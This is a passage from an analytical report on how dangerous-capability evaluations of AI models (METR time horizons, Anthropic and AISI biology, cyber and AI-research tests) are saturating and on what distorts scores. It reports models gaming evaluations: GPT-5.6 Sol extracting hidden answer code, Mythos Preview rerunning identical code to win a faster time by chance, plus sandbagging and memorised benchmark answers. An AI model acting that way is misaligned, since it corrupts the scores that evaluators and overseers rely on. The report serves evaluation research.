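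Neither number can be trusted, because both lie far beyond the longest task in the suite. Changes to tasks shorter than 15 minutes moved the estimated limit by a factor of eight. A developer that relied on such a figure would be relying on the shape of the curve, with no observed failure near the limit.

### Why the trend is firmer than the level

Estimates of how fast horizons are growing are more reliable. According to METR's January figures, the horizon of the best models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. These figures differ a good deal, but they all describe rapid exponential growth.

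*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis for which AI wrote nearly all of the code, suggests that uncertainty about human times has little effect on the trend. The reanalysis allowed for several weaknesses in the timing of tasks, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed much more. If the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 12-hour estimate into about 5 hours or about 28.

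If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger programmers may have attempted the harder tasks, which could cause such an error. He could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

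ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also shows that some corrections raise the horizon estimates. METR counts only successful human attempts, although a person who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task is hard. When he accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, about as much as they fell when METR adjusted for noise.

A reliable growth rate may be enough for forecasting AI progress. But a developer deciding about a particular model needs to know its level, because a capability threshold is a point on the scale. If the level could be wrong by a factor of two either way, and horizons double about every four months, nobody can tell from the chart whether a model crossed the threshold four months ago or will cross it four months from now.

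### "At least 16 hours"

Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for METR's task suite to give an ordinary estimate. When METR added an early version of the model to the chart on 8 May 2026, it published a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Like solving 20 tasks out of 20, that result sets a lower limit but no upper limit. The true horizon could be 20 hours or 200. Readers can easily mistake such a figure for an estimate. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, described the model as completing some tasks that take skilled people "roughly 16 hours", though it also relayed METR's caution about noise.

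When METR released the enlarged suite in January, it acknowledged that the latest models already failed relatively few of the tasks and said that raising the limit of what it could measure was a priority. Its figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol also depend on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

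The longer tasks raised the upper end of the range METR could measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, two and a half times the task length at which METR had called its measurements unreliable in May.

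METR partly recovered its ability to measure the best models on software work that a computer can check. A figure of about a week is more informative than "at least 16 hours", but it is a central estimate. To argue that a model was below a threshold, a developer would need the upper end of the interval, which depends on how many of the new long tasks Astra failed and how accurately METR knows the time they take. If the new times are as rough as METR's earlier estimates, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160.

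The recovery may also be brief. If horizons double every 3.6 months and a suite's longest tasks are four times the best model's horizon, a new model's horizon will reach the length of those tasks in about seven months. The interval around the horizon estimate would start to widen well before then, as it did with Opus 4.6.

METR found clearer failures on work that requires judgement. In one exercise, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

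In the 20-task example, a score of zero would set an upper limit on a model's ability but no lower one, the reverse of a perfect score. If a model failed all 20 tasks of difficulty 0, a tester could say with 95% confidence that its ability was below −1.8, but not how far below. A rule-out evaluation is meant to produce this kind of result. METR chose its tasks because they bear on whether AI could automate AI research, and a model that cannot think of a useful evaluation cannot yet fully replace the people who do.

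It is less certain how much can be concluded from that limit. METR's employees used their own judgement to decide which designs were "useful", and the result is most informative if they would have approved a good share of designs by human researchers. A model could also greatly speed up AI research without inventing any evaluations, by programming for the people who do. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against complete automation than against a large acceleration. As with other capability tests, better elicitation might also have changed the result.

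### Are the tasks too unlike real work?

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or endanger anyone, because the programming tasks are contrived. He takes much of his evidence from METR's own paper, which lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. The model never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to economise on a scarce resource, and few penalise it for a single mistake. Witkin also thinks the sample of people who provided the human completion times was too small and too biased.

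METR accepts most of the point about realism. It says in its FAQ that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real economic work and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job. It reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. It also advises comparing a model with a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project, since experienced staff would often finish the same task faster.

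Unlike Witkin, METR thinks the measurements are still informative. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons there started from different levels. The judgement-heavy tasks from November are also a practical response to the criticism, whether or not METR had Witkin in mind.

If clean tasks are easier than messy ones, a model that fails the clean version will probably fail the messy one too, so an unrealistic test can still rule out a capability. Witkin's complaint that tests are unrealistic is serious for people who read a high score as proof that AI can do a job. It matters less to someone who wants to show that a weak model is harmless, at least until the model starts passing. After that, the developer might argue that real work is still too messy for the model, but it would need evidence from messy work.

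That argument would be least convincing in cybersecurity, where some dangerous tasks are about as clean as METR's. An attack on software either succeeds or fails, and the attacker's computer can check which. A failed attempt may have little consequence, so the attacker can try again. METR's tasks share these features, which make them a poor model of an office job but a fairly good model of a search for security holes.

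Records of real work suggest a large gap elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

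Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of just over two hours. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it is far below the working week reported for Astra on METR's suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He thinks tests that a machine can score will always favour clear-cut tasks. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

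The gap between the two horizons is hard to interpret because they measure different things. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well and would probably finish the same task faster. That alone would make OpenAI's internal horizon look shorter. Researchers also change the mix of tasks as they learn what agents are good for. If they hand over harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability does.

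Such records contain plenty of failures, but these don't establish an upper limit on what an agent can do. OpenAI's researchers were trying to get their work done, not to find the most that an agent could do. A person with a deadline who sees an agent go wrong will often step in and finish the job, so the record shows only that the agent did not complete the task alone.

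## Which tests for dangerous capabilities no longer rule anything out?

METR's tasks measure how well models do software work in general. Developers use more specialised tests to judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the automation of AI research. Anthropic reported results on more than 20 of these tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, and conceded that many had stopped being useful.

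In biology, the automated tests for the next safety level, ASL-4, were "largely saturated" and no longer helped rule that level out. The model had also saturated most of the automated tests of AI research, and Anthropic expected to stop running them. In cybersecurity, it had saturated all of Anthropic's existing tests, so the company could no longer use them to track progress.

Anthropic did not conclude that the model was dangerous. Under its definition, when a model passes a rule-out test, it means only that the test can no longer rule out the ability. Most of the company's tests cover abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for a harm.

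Anthropic also used the word "saturated" loosely. In CyberGym, one of its cybersecurity tests, models try to reproduce known security holes in open-source software. Opus 4.6 succeeded on only 66% of the tasks in February, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 83% two months later, so the test could still measure substantial improvement after Opus 4.6. On a virology test, Opus 4.6 got fewer than half the questions right, but that result could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities because human experts had averaged 22%.

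### Biology and chemistry

There was no chemistry benchmark to saturate. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own in February and relied on monitoring how people used the model. In April, it had two specialists in chemical weapons defence probe Mythos Preview by hand. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assesses nuclear and radiological risks for Anthropic, which doesn't publish the results.

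Anthropic had separate biology tests for two thresholds. The lower one, ASL-3, concerned help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerned substantial help for a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The tests for the lower threshold were the first that could no longer show a model was below it.

In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview nearly matched human experts on LAB-Bench, a practical biology test. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 still included LAB-Bench in its list of weapons-related tests, along with a set of questions about bioweapons knowledge. By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped both from the list. It explained that it had left out tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated, since they could not show either that a model had a dangerous capability or that it lacked one. It kept one part of LAB-Bench,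 about reading figures in biology papers, as a measure of general scientific skill.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote its questions, which combine text with images and ask which of several statements are true. An answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one, so blind guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about 3% of the time. Experts averaged 22.1%, which Anthropic adopted as its threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, scored 39.7%, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, and Mythos Preview scored 57.4%.

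Mythos Preview still fails more than four questions in ten, so VCT can show whether the next model knows more virology, but it can't show that a model knows less than an expert. The score also doesn't mean that Mythos Preview is two and a half times as good a virologist as the people it beat, because they can also run a laboratory, which multiple-choice questions don't measure.

In two longer exercises, a model works through the design and laboratory planning involved in acquiring a dangerous virus. Anthropic decided that a score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 capability and one above 80% would count towards ruling it in. With the best of five attempts counted, Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the first exercise and 90% on the second, while the older Sonnet 4.5 had scored 89% and 88%. Mythos Preview then scored 81% and 94%. Sonnet 4.5 is generally the weakest of the three models but scored highest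 on the first exercise, which suggests that this exercise no longer separates strong models from one another.

One test in this group still produces informative failures. It checks whether a model can design genetic sequences that would both work and get past the screening that gene-synthesis companies apply to orders. Every model managed one or the other at least some of the time, but none reliably managed both. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, even though it did better on the other automated biology tests, so the result is hard to read as a measure of overall biological ability. It sets an upper bound only on this one skill, against the particular screening methods in the test.

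The automated tests for the higher threshold stayed useful only a little longer. SecureBio's "creative biology" questions ask about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways. Biology PhDs averaged 14% on a subset of them, and Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the full set. Anthropic expected that a model that did badly on these questions would be unable to help with creative weapons development, but it did not know what score should worry it. It also feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which each new model improves a little and nobody notices when one crosses an important line. For those reasons, it had never treated scores on these questions as strong evidence that a model was below the threshold.

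Anthropic also had six computational biology tasks, built with Faculty.ai. Each had a lower threshold, and a score below it could rule out dangerous capabilities. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's first model to exceed all six thresholds, and this result contributed to the talk of saturation in February. In April, Anthropic dropped the tasks, citing new concerns about how they were specified and scored. It said they had played only a very limited part in earlier decisions.

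The same April report introduced a replacement, a sequence-design exercise that Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had given to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Models received a small set of experimental measurements, predicted how well other sequences would work, and then designed better ones. The data were unpublished, so no model could have memorised them. Anthropic set two thresholds in advance, the 75th percentile of the human results and the best human result. Mythos Preview's average passed the first threshold but not the second on both prediction and design. The test therefore started with some headroom, but only between very good people and the best person.

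Anthropic called skill at this exercise necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences, and the same caution applies to all these tests. The company is unsure how gains on a test translate into real-world gains, and how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge. Most experts it surveyed considered such skill important, though some thought people overstate it as a barrier. If the majority is right, a model could get full marks on all the knowledge tests and still leave a novice unable to do the laboratory work, as the trial with mid-2025 models seemed to suggest. If hands-on skill matters less than most of them think, high scores on those tests are a stronger sign of danger than they appear.

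### Cyberattacks

Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player proves a break-in by retrieving a secret string of text hidden in a deliberately weak system. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 up to 30 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. The model solved 45 of 49 challenges in five categories. Anthropic considered the network challenges especially informative about catastrophic risk, but there were few of them and it rated none harder than medium, so a perfect score on them is little evidence of how a model would perform on hard networks.

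Models quickly stopped failing Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four competitions. On the challenges Anthropic ran, Sonnet 4.5's attempts succeeded 60% of the time on average, Opus 4.5's 79% and Opus 4.6's 93%. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 challenges it was given in all ten attempts. Anthropic then judged that Cybench was no longer informative enough about frontier models.

The consequences differed from those in biology because Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyber capability. The company lost a way of measuring progress, but no score on these tests would have triggered stronger safeguards, and it had never formally tied a release decision to them. It did informally use some of them to rule out dangerous capabilities, because a model that couldn't break into small, deliberately vulnerable programs on a server was unlikely to be much use against real ones,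 which are more complex and change often. Opus 4.6 solved five of the seven challenges of this kind.

Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks used by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports scores of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4 on the expert tasks in an advanced suite.

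Each of these tasks tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in sequence across several machines. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether models can complete such a sequence. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to carry out the rest of the attack on its own.

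Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack in "The Last Ones". GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts. It couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", a harder simulation of an industrial control system, which no model had completed at that point. In later testing by AISI, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts.

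In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to set an upper bound using this kind of evidence. An outside tester had found that the model could not solve a simulated industrial environment, and Anthropic wrote that this failure bounded the size of the improvement over earlier models. Anthropic did not name the simulation, which may or may not have been Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial network. By May, a later version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower. AISI warned that new versions of an existing model can change estimates of what frontier AI can do, even without a new release. An upper bound set for one version therefore may not apply to a later version with the same name.

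Small numbers of attempts weaken such bounds further. Ten failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26%. Limits on a model's budget also weaken them. The outside testers called their results lower bounds because Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit on how much text it could process. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI, which had also estimated time horizons for cyber tasks, could not calculate them reliably without a cap on the models' budgets, because the models would succeed too often.

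Completing "The Last Ones" is easier than breaking into a well-run company's network, because AISI's networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that succeeds three times in ten could keep trying there, but on a real network its first clumsy attempt might get it thrown out. Anthropic appropriately limited its conclusion from the outside tests to the claim that Mythos Preview could attack at least small company networks with weak security from start to finish.

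For finding security holes, however, direct evidence had made proxies unnecessary. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, with very little human guidance, found previously unknown holes in real software and turned many of them into working demonstrations of an attack. The model still failed at a few things, such as finding a new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted programs). In September, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models yet in cybersecurity, and the tests it highlighted included newer ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

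### Automated AI research

Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its threshold for AI research was a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Its automated tests each covered one part of that job. In separate tests, a model had to speed up low-level computing code, make a small language model train faster, and write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) for an unfamiliar programming language. Anthropic estimated how many hours an expert would need to reach various scores.

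The code-speeding task shows that a ceiling from such a test can depend on the harness, the software used to run the model. Anthropic equated a 200-fold speed-up with about eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with about 40. Opus 4.6 managed 190-fold with the company's usual harness and 427-fold on the same task with an experimental one. Had Anthropic tried only its usual harness, it could have reported that the model fell short of a day's expert work, even though a better harness took it past a week's. Anthropic took the result as a sign that current tools were limiting the model's performance. Mythos Preview later reached 399-fold with the usual harness.

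Models passed other thresholds by wide margins. Anthropic considered a four-fold speed-up in training a small language model equivalent to four to eight hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold speed-up. The margins were small in a second suite, which used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had done. Anthropic had chosen a score of 0.6 as a conservative line, below which it could confidently rule out that a model had reached the capability threshold. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 and Mythos Preview scored 0.65. If the line had been slightly higher, the test could have ruled this out for another model or two.

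Opus 4.6 still scored below the threshold on two tests. It solved an average of 21.2 out of 45 harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, the corrected set of real programming problems, just under the 50% Anthropic required. But that test belonged to an earlier checkpoint, and Anthropic had already met the safeguards attached to it. In the second test, a model had to write a compiler that handled 90% of the complex test cases to match an estimated 40 hours of human work. Opus 4.6 reached 66% and Mythos Preview 77%. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in April that Mythos Preview exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on all these tasks, which is inconsistent with its own compiler figure.

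The compiler result could in principle support a modest upper bound, but Anthropic did not use it for one. That seems right, because a researcher could be excellent without ever writing a compiler, and a different harness might improve the result as much as it did in the task of speeding up code.

High scores also did not show that the models could replace researchers, because all these tasks have a clear goal and a score that a computer can calculate. A model can beat the 40-hour mark on an optimisation test and still waste effort on real work. Anthropic reported that when an employee asked Mythos Preview to optimise some real code, the model finished improving it and then ran about 160 further experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a faster time by chance.

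An outside tester used a task closer to research, an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. Opus 4.6 rediscovered two of them and Mythos Preview rediscovered four. An experienced engineer might have needed several days to a week to find and implement those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and partly because it ran out of time. With only one insight left to find, the test has very little room to measure further improvement, and the time limit makes the missed insight doubtful evidence of an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

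Because the tests could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, Anthropic based its February conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3. But he thought the system for making such decisions had broken down, leaving the company to rely on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". He added that every other developer's system was worse.

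By April the threshold had changed. Anthropic now asked whether a model could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. This is a higher bar than replacing one junior researcher, so a model could pass the old threshold without reaching the new one. The old tests were even less informative about the new threshold. A model that can't do a junior researcher's tasks can't replace the whole staff, but Mythos Preview no longer failed most of those tasks.

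Anthropic also built its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It found that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, the same problem as the perfect score in the 20-task example. Few were near the model's level, so the estimate of its ability had wide error bars. Anthropic called the supply of frontier benchmarks "still a bottleneck".

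### Ceilings borrowed from other models

A benchmark that can't show whether a model is below a dangerous threshold may still show how it compares with another model, and Anthropic has used its old tests this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes overall that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic then placed Claude Sonnet 5 below the AI research threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, rates that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

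If Mythos 5 is below a threshold and Sonnet 5 is weaker in every relevant way, then Sonnet 5 is below it too. Such comparisons are easy to make and don't require knowing how a score relates to real danger. But they only work if an upper bound has already been set for the stronger model, and any mistake about that model carries over to the weaker ones. They also need tests that still rank models correctly, which the first virology exercise apparently did not do, since it placed Sonnet 4.5 ahead of Mythos Preview. And they can't set an upper bound for a model that is stronger than all its predecessors.

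### One ceiling still claimed: novel weapons

Anthropic's current policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic has put CB-1 safeguards on its strongest models but has continued to find that they do not reach CB-2, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

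The April finding for Mythos Preview was the first in a system card under the new policy. To support this upper bound, Anthropic relied chiefly on specialists' judgements and a trial with biologists, while the automated tests contributed little.

More than a dozen specialists tried to get help from a version of the model with its safeguards removed, then rated that help from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 meant specific information that would save an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. Anthropic had planned to take CB-2 capability seriously if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. No expert gave a 4, two biologists gave a 3, and the median was 2. The specialists praised the model for compressing weeks of reading into one session. They criticised it for overcomplicating plans, presenting speculation as confidently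 as established fact, and elaborating on a user's bad ideas instead of challenging them.

In the trial, ten biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic would have considered the model's ability notable if outside graders had judged even one plan both likely to work and substantially improved by the model. The graders found no such plan and rated the results as similar to those with earlier models. Specialists could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so the task was possible.

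This is better evidence than a failed multiple-choice test because it concerns what people achieve with the model, and because Anthropic stated in advance what would have counted against it. The weaknesses the graders saw also matched those the specialists described. But the samples are small. By the same arithmetic as for ten failed cyberattacks, up to 26% of such biologists could have succeeded with the model and the trial might still have found none who did. A success rate far below that would be alarming for a weapon worse than COVID-19.

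The trial also recruited biologists without weapons expertise, while the CB-2 threshold mentions teams with expert support. Anthropic thought the model gave limited help to groups that couldn't already develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up groups that could. The specialists rated how useful a conversation was, which is relevant to that question but doesn't directly measure how much faster a programme would go.

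Whether the ceiling holds also depends a good deal on what "significantly help" means. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to the relevant groups, simply by making them more productive. It said it had meant something larger, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the wording. This is a reasonable account of what the threshold is for, but under the literal reading the same test results would not support the ceiling.

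A third trial shows how changing a threshold can change what a result means. Biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a known virus, and graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the procedure fail. Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 such mistakes would be an important sign of growing capability. By the Opus 4.6 report, it had consulted experts and lowered the threshold to 1.8, because it thought this better reflected the difficulty of turning a written protocol into real work. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 mistakes, above both thresholds. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, below the original threshold but above the new one.

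Anthropic made that change before it had the Mythos Preview result, and by April it was using the trial as evidence about known weapons, so the change did not decide the CB-2 finding. Its reason was also fair, since even a perfect protocol would leave work that experts find difficult. But the trial still had headroom mainly because of the change.

By June, Anthropic had again found that its newest model, Mythos 5, had not crossed CB-2, but it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. The threshold's example is a moderately resourced team, so the finding now depends on the difference between moderately resourced and well-resourced groups, or on how much help counts as significant. The trial of ten biologists was not designed to settle either question.

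The table lists the main tests and the threshold score for each. Passing the threshold removes a reason to think a model is safe, but doesn't by itself show that the model is dangerous.

| Test | What it measures | Score that mattered | Result | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | | | |
| LAB-Bench | Practical biology questions | About 79% (experts, on faulty laboratory instructions) | 75%, o1-preview, 2024 | Off Anthropic's list of weapons tests by February 2026 |
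| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology questions with images | 22.1% (experts) | 39.7%, Sonnet 4.5; 57.4%, Mythos Preview | Can rank models, but can't show less than expert knowledge |
| Long virology exercises | Multi-step design and planning | Below 50% to rule out ASL-3 | 81% and 94%, Mythos Preview | Almost nothing |
| DNA screening test | Designing sequences that work and pass screening | Doing both reliably | No model tested | A limit on one skill |
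| Dyno sequence design | Predicting and designing sequences | 75th percentile of people, then the best person | Mythos Preview passed the first mark only | The gap to the best person |
| **Cyberattack** | | | | |
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag challenges | No formal threshold | 93%, Opus 4.6; 100%, Mythos Preview | Nothing |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known security holes | No formal threshold | 83%, Mythos Preview | Some headroom, but no agreed link to danger |
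| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on an undefended network | Completing every step | 3 of 10, GPT-5.5; 6 of 10, newer Mythos Preview | Reliability |
| Cooling Tower | Attack on an industrial control system | Completing the attack | 3 of 10, newer Mythos Preview | Reliability |
| **AI research** | | | | |
| Code-speeding task | Optimising low-level code | 300-fold (about 40 hours of expert work) | 427-fold, Opus 4.6 with an experimental harness | Nothing |
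| Compiler task | Writing a compiler for a new language | 90% of complex cases (about 40 hours) | 77%, Mythos Preview | Some headroom, which Anthropic doesn't rely on |
| Anthropic's second research suite | Scaled-down research projects | Below 0.6 to rule out the old threshold | 0.604, Opus 4.5; 0.65, Mythos Preview | Can rank models, but can't rule out the old threshold |

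## Which errors make a score too high, and which make it too low?

A capability ceiling is falsely reassuring when the test score behind it is too low, not when it is too high. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model scores 30%. If the model saw some of the answers in training, its real ability is below 30%, still under the 40% threshold. If the tester cut its attempts short, its real ability could be 50%, and the developer would be releasing a dangerous model because its score looked safe.

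A simple sum shows the difference:

score = ability + inflation − suppression

Inflation is the points a model got without having the ability being tested, and suppression is the points it could have earned but didn't. However large the inflation, the model's ability can be higher than its score only if there is suppression, and if the amount of suppression is unknown, ability could be far higher. A developer who wants an upper bound can therefore tolerate a good deal of inflation as long as the score stays low, but has to find and remove suppression. A company advertising what its model can do needs a lower bound, so it has to find and remove inflation instead.

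The two kinds of error don't reliably cancel out. If memorised answers add ten points and a poor harness takes ten away, the score is right by luck. If the next model has memorised nothing but runs in the same harness, its score will be ten points too low.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) lists five hazards that can distort a score. Contamination and reward hacking, which means getting credit through a flaw in the task or the scorer, make the score too high. Refusals and sandbagging make it too low. Broken tasks usually lower it too, because they reject correct answers, but a task that leaves its answer file where the model can read it raises the score. Weak harnesses and small budgets, which OpenAI treats separately, also lower scores.

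### Leaked answers

If 60 of the 100 questions on a test have answers online, a model that scores 30 still worked out at most 30 answers for itself, so the leak doesn't invalidate an upper bound of 30. A model that scores 85 may have remembered 60 answers and worked out 25, or it may have been able to work out all 85, so its score isn't enough to tell whether it is good or bad at the subject.

The leak also reduces the test's headroom. Models that have memorised the 60 answers can fail only the other 40 questions, so fewer questions can show their limits. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, suggests that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it.

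Inflation becomes dangerous when a developer uses one model's score to set an upper bound for another, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Suppose one model scores 80, including 20 memorised answers, and a new model scores 75 with none. The new model looks weaker but is stronger, so the developer would be wrong to treat the first model's capabilities as an upper bound on the new model's.

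SWE-bench Verified, the corrected set of programming problems, had some errors that made scores too high and others that made them too low. In each of its 500 problems, the model receives a bug report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the bug was fixed. Hidden tests then check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

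OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one original repair fixed three bugs but the description covered only the third, so models often fixed that bug correctly and still failed the tests.

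These flaws lower scores. OpenAI found them in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. It chose problems that were hardest for models, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, but those 82 flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed problems could have accounted for most of the remaining 19%.

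The models' memory of the problems was raising the same scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns, varying its approach, to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some problems. Gemini needed only a problem's ID number to give the line numbers of the fix. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the project's later history.

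The flaws made it more useful to remember the original repair, since a model that had seen it would know a function name that others couldn't guess. In the Hacker News discussion of the audit, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a commenter who introduced himself as a co-creator of SWE-bench said the top score had reached 93.9%. At that score, the leading model failed about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 flawed ones. Either those problems were easier than OpenAI's engineers thought, or the model had seen the answers, and we can't tell which from the score.

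A few broken problems can change whether a model reaches a threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.2 of the 45 problems in this benchmark, just under Anthropic's 50% threshold. If just three of the 45 were impossible, it solved more than half of the other 42.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. Pass rates on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI reported a similar audit of Pro.

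### Scores won by cheating

Memorised answers are hard to spot in a finished test, but cheating often shows up in the record of the run. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for reward hacking in these records, and several people review the suspicious runs before it corrects the scores. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.4's successes at first implied a 50% time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted the successes that came from reward hacking.

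The review could not produce a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts the model's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ordinary harness. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

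| How the cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
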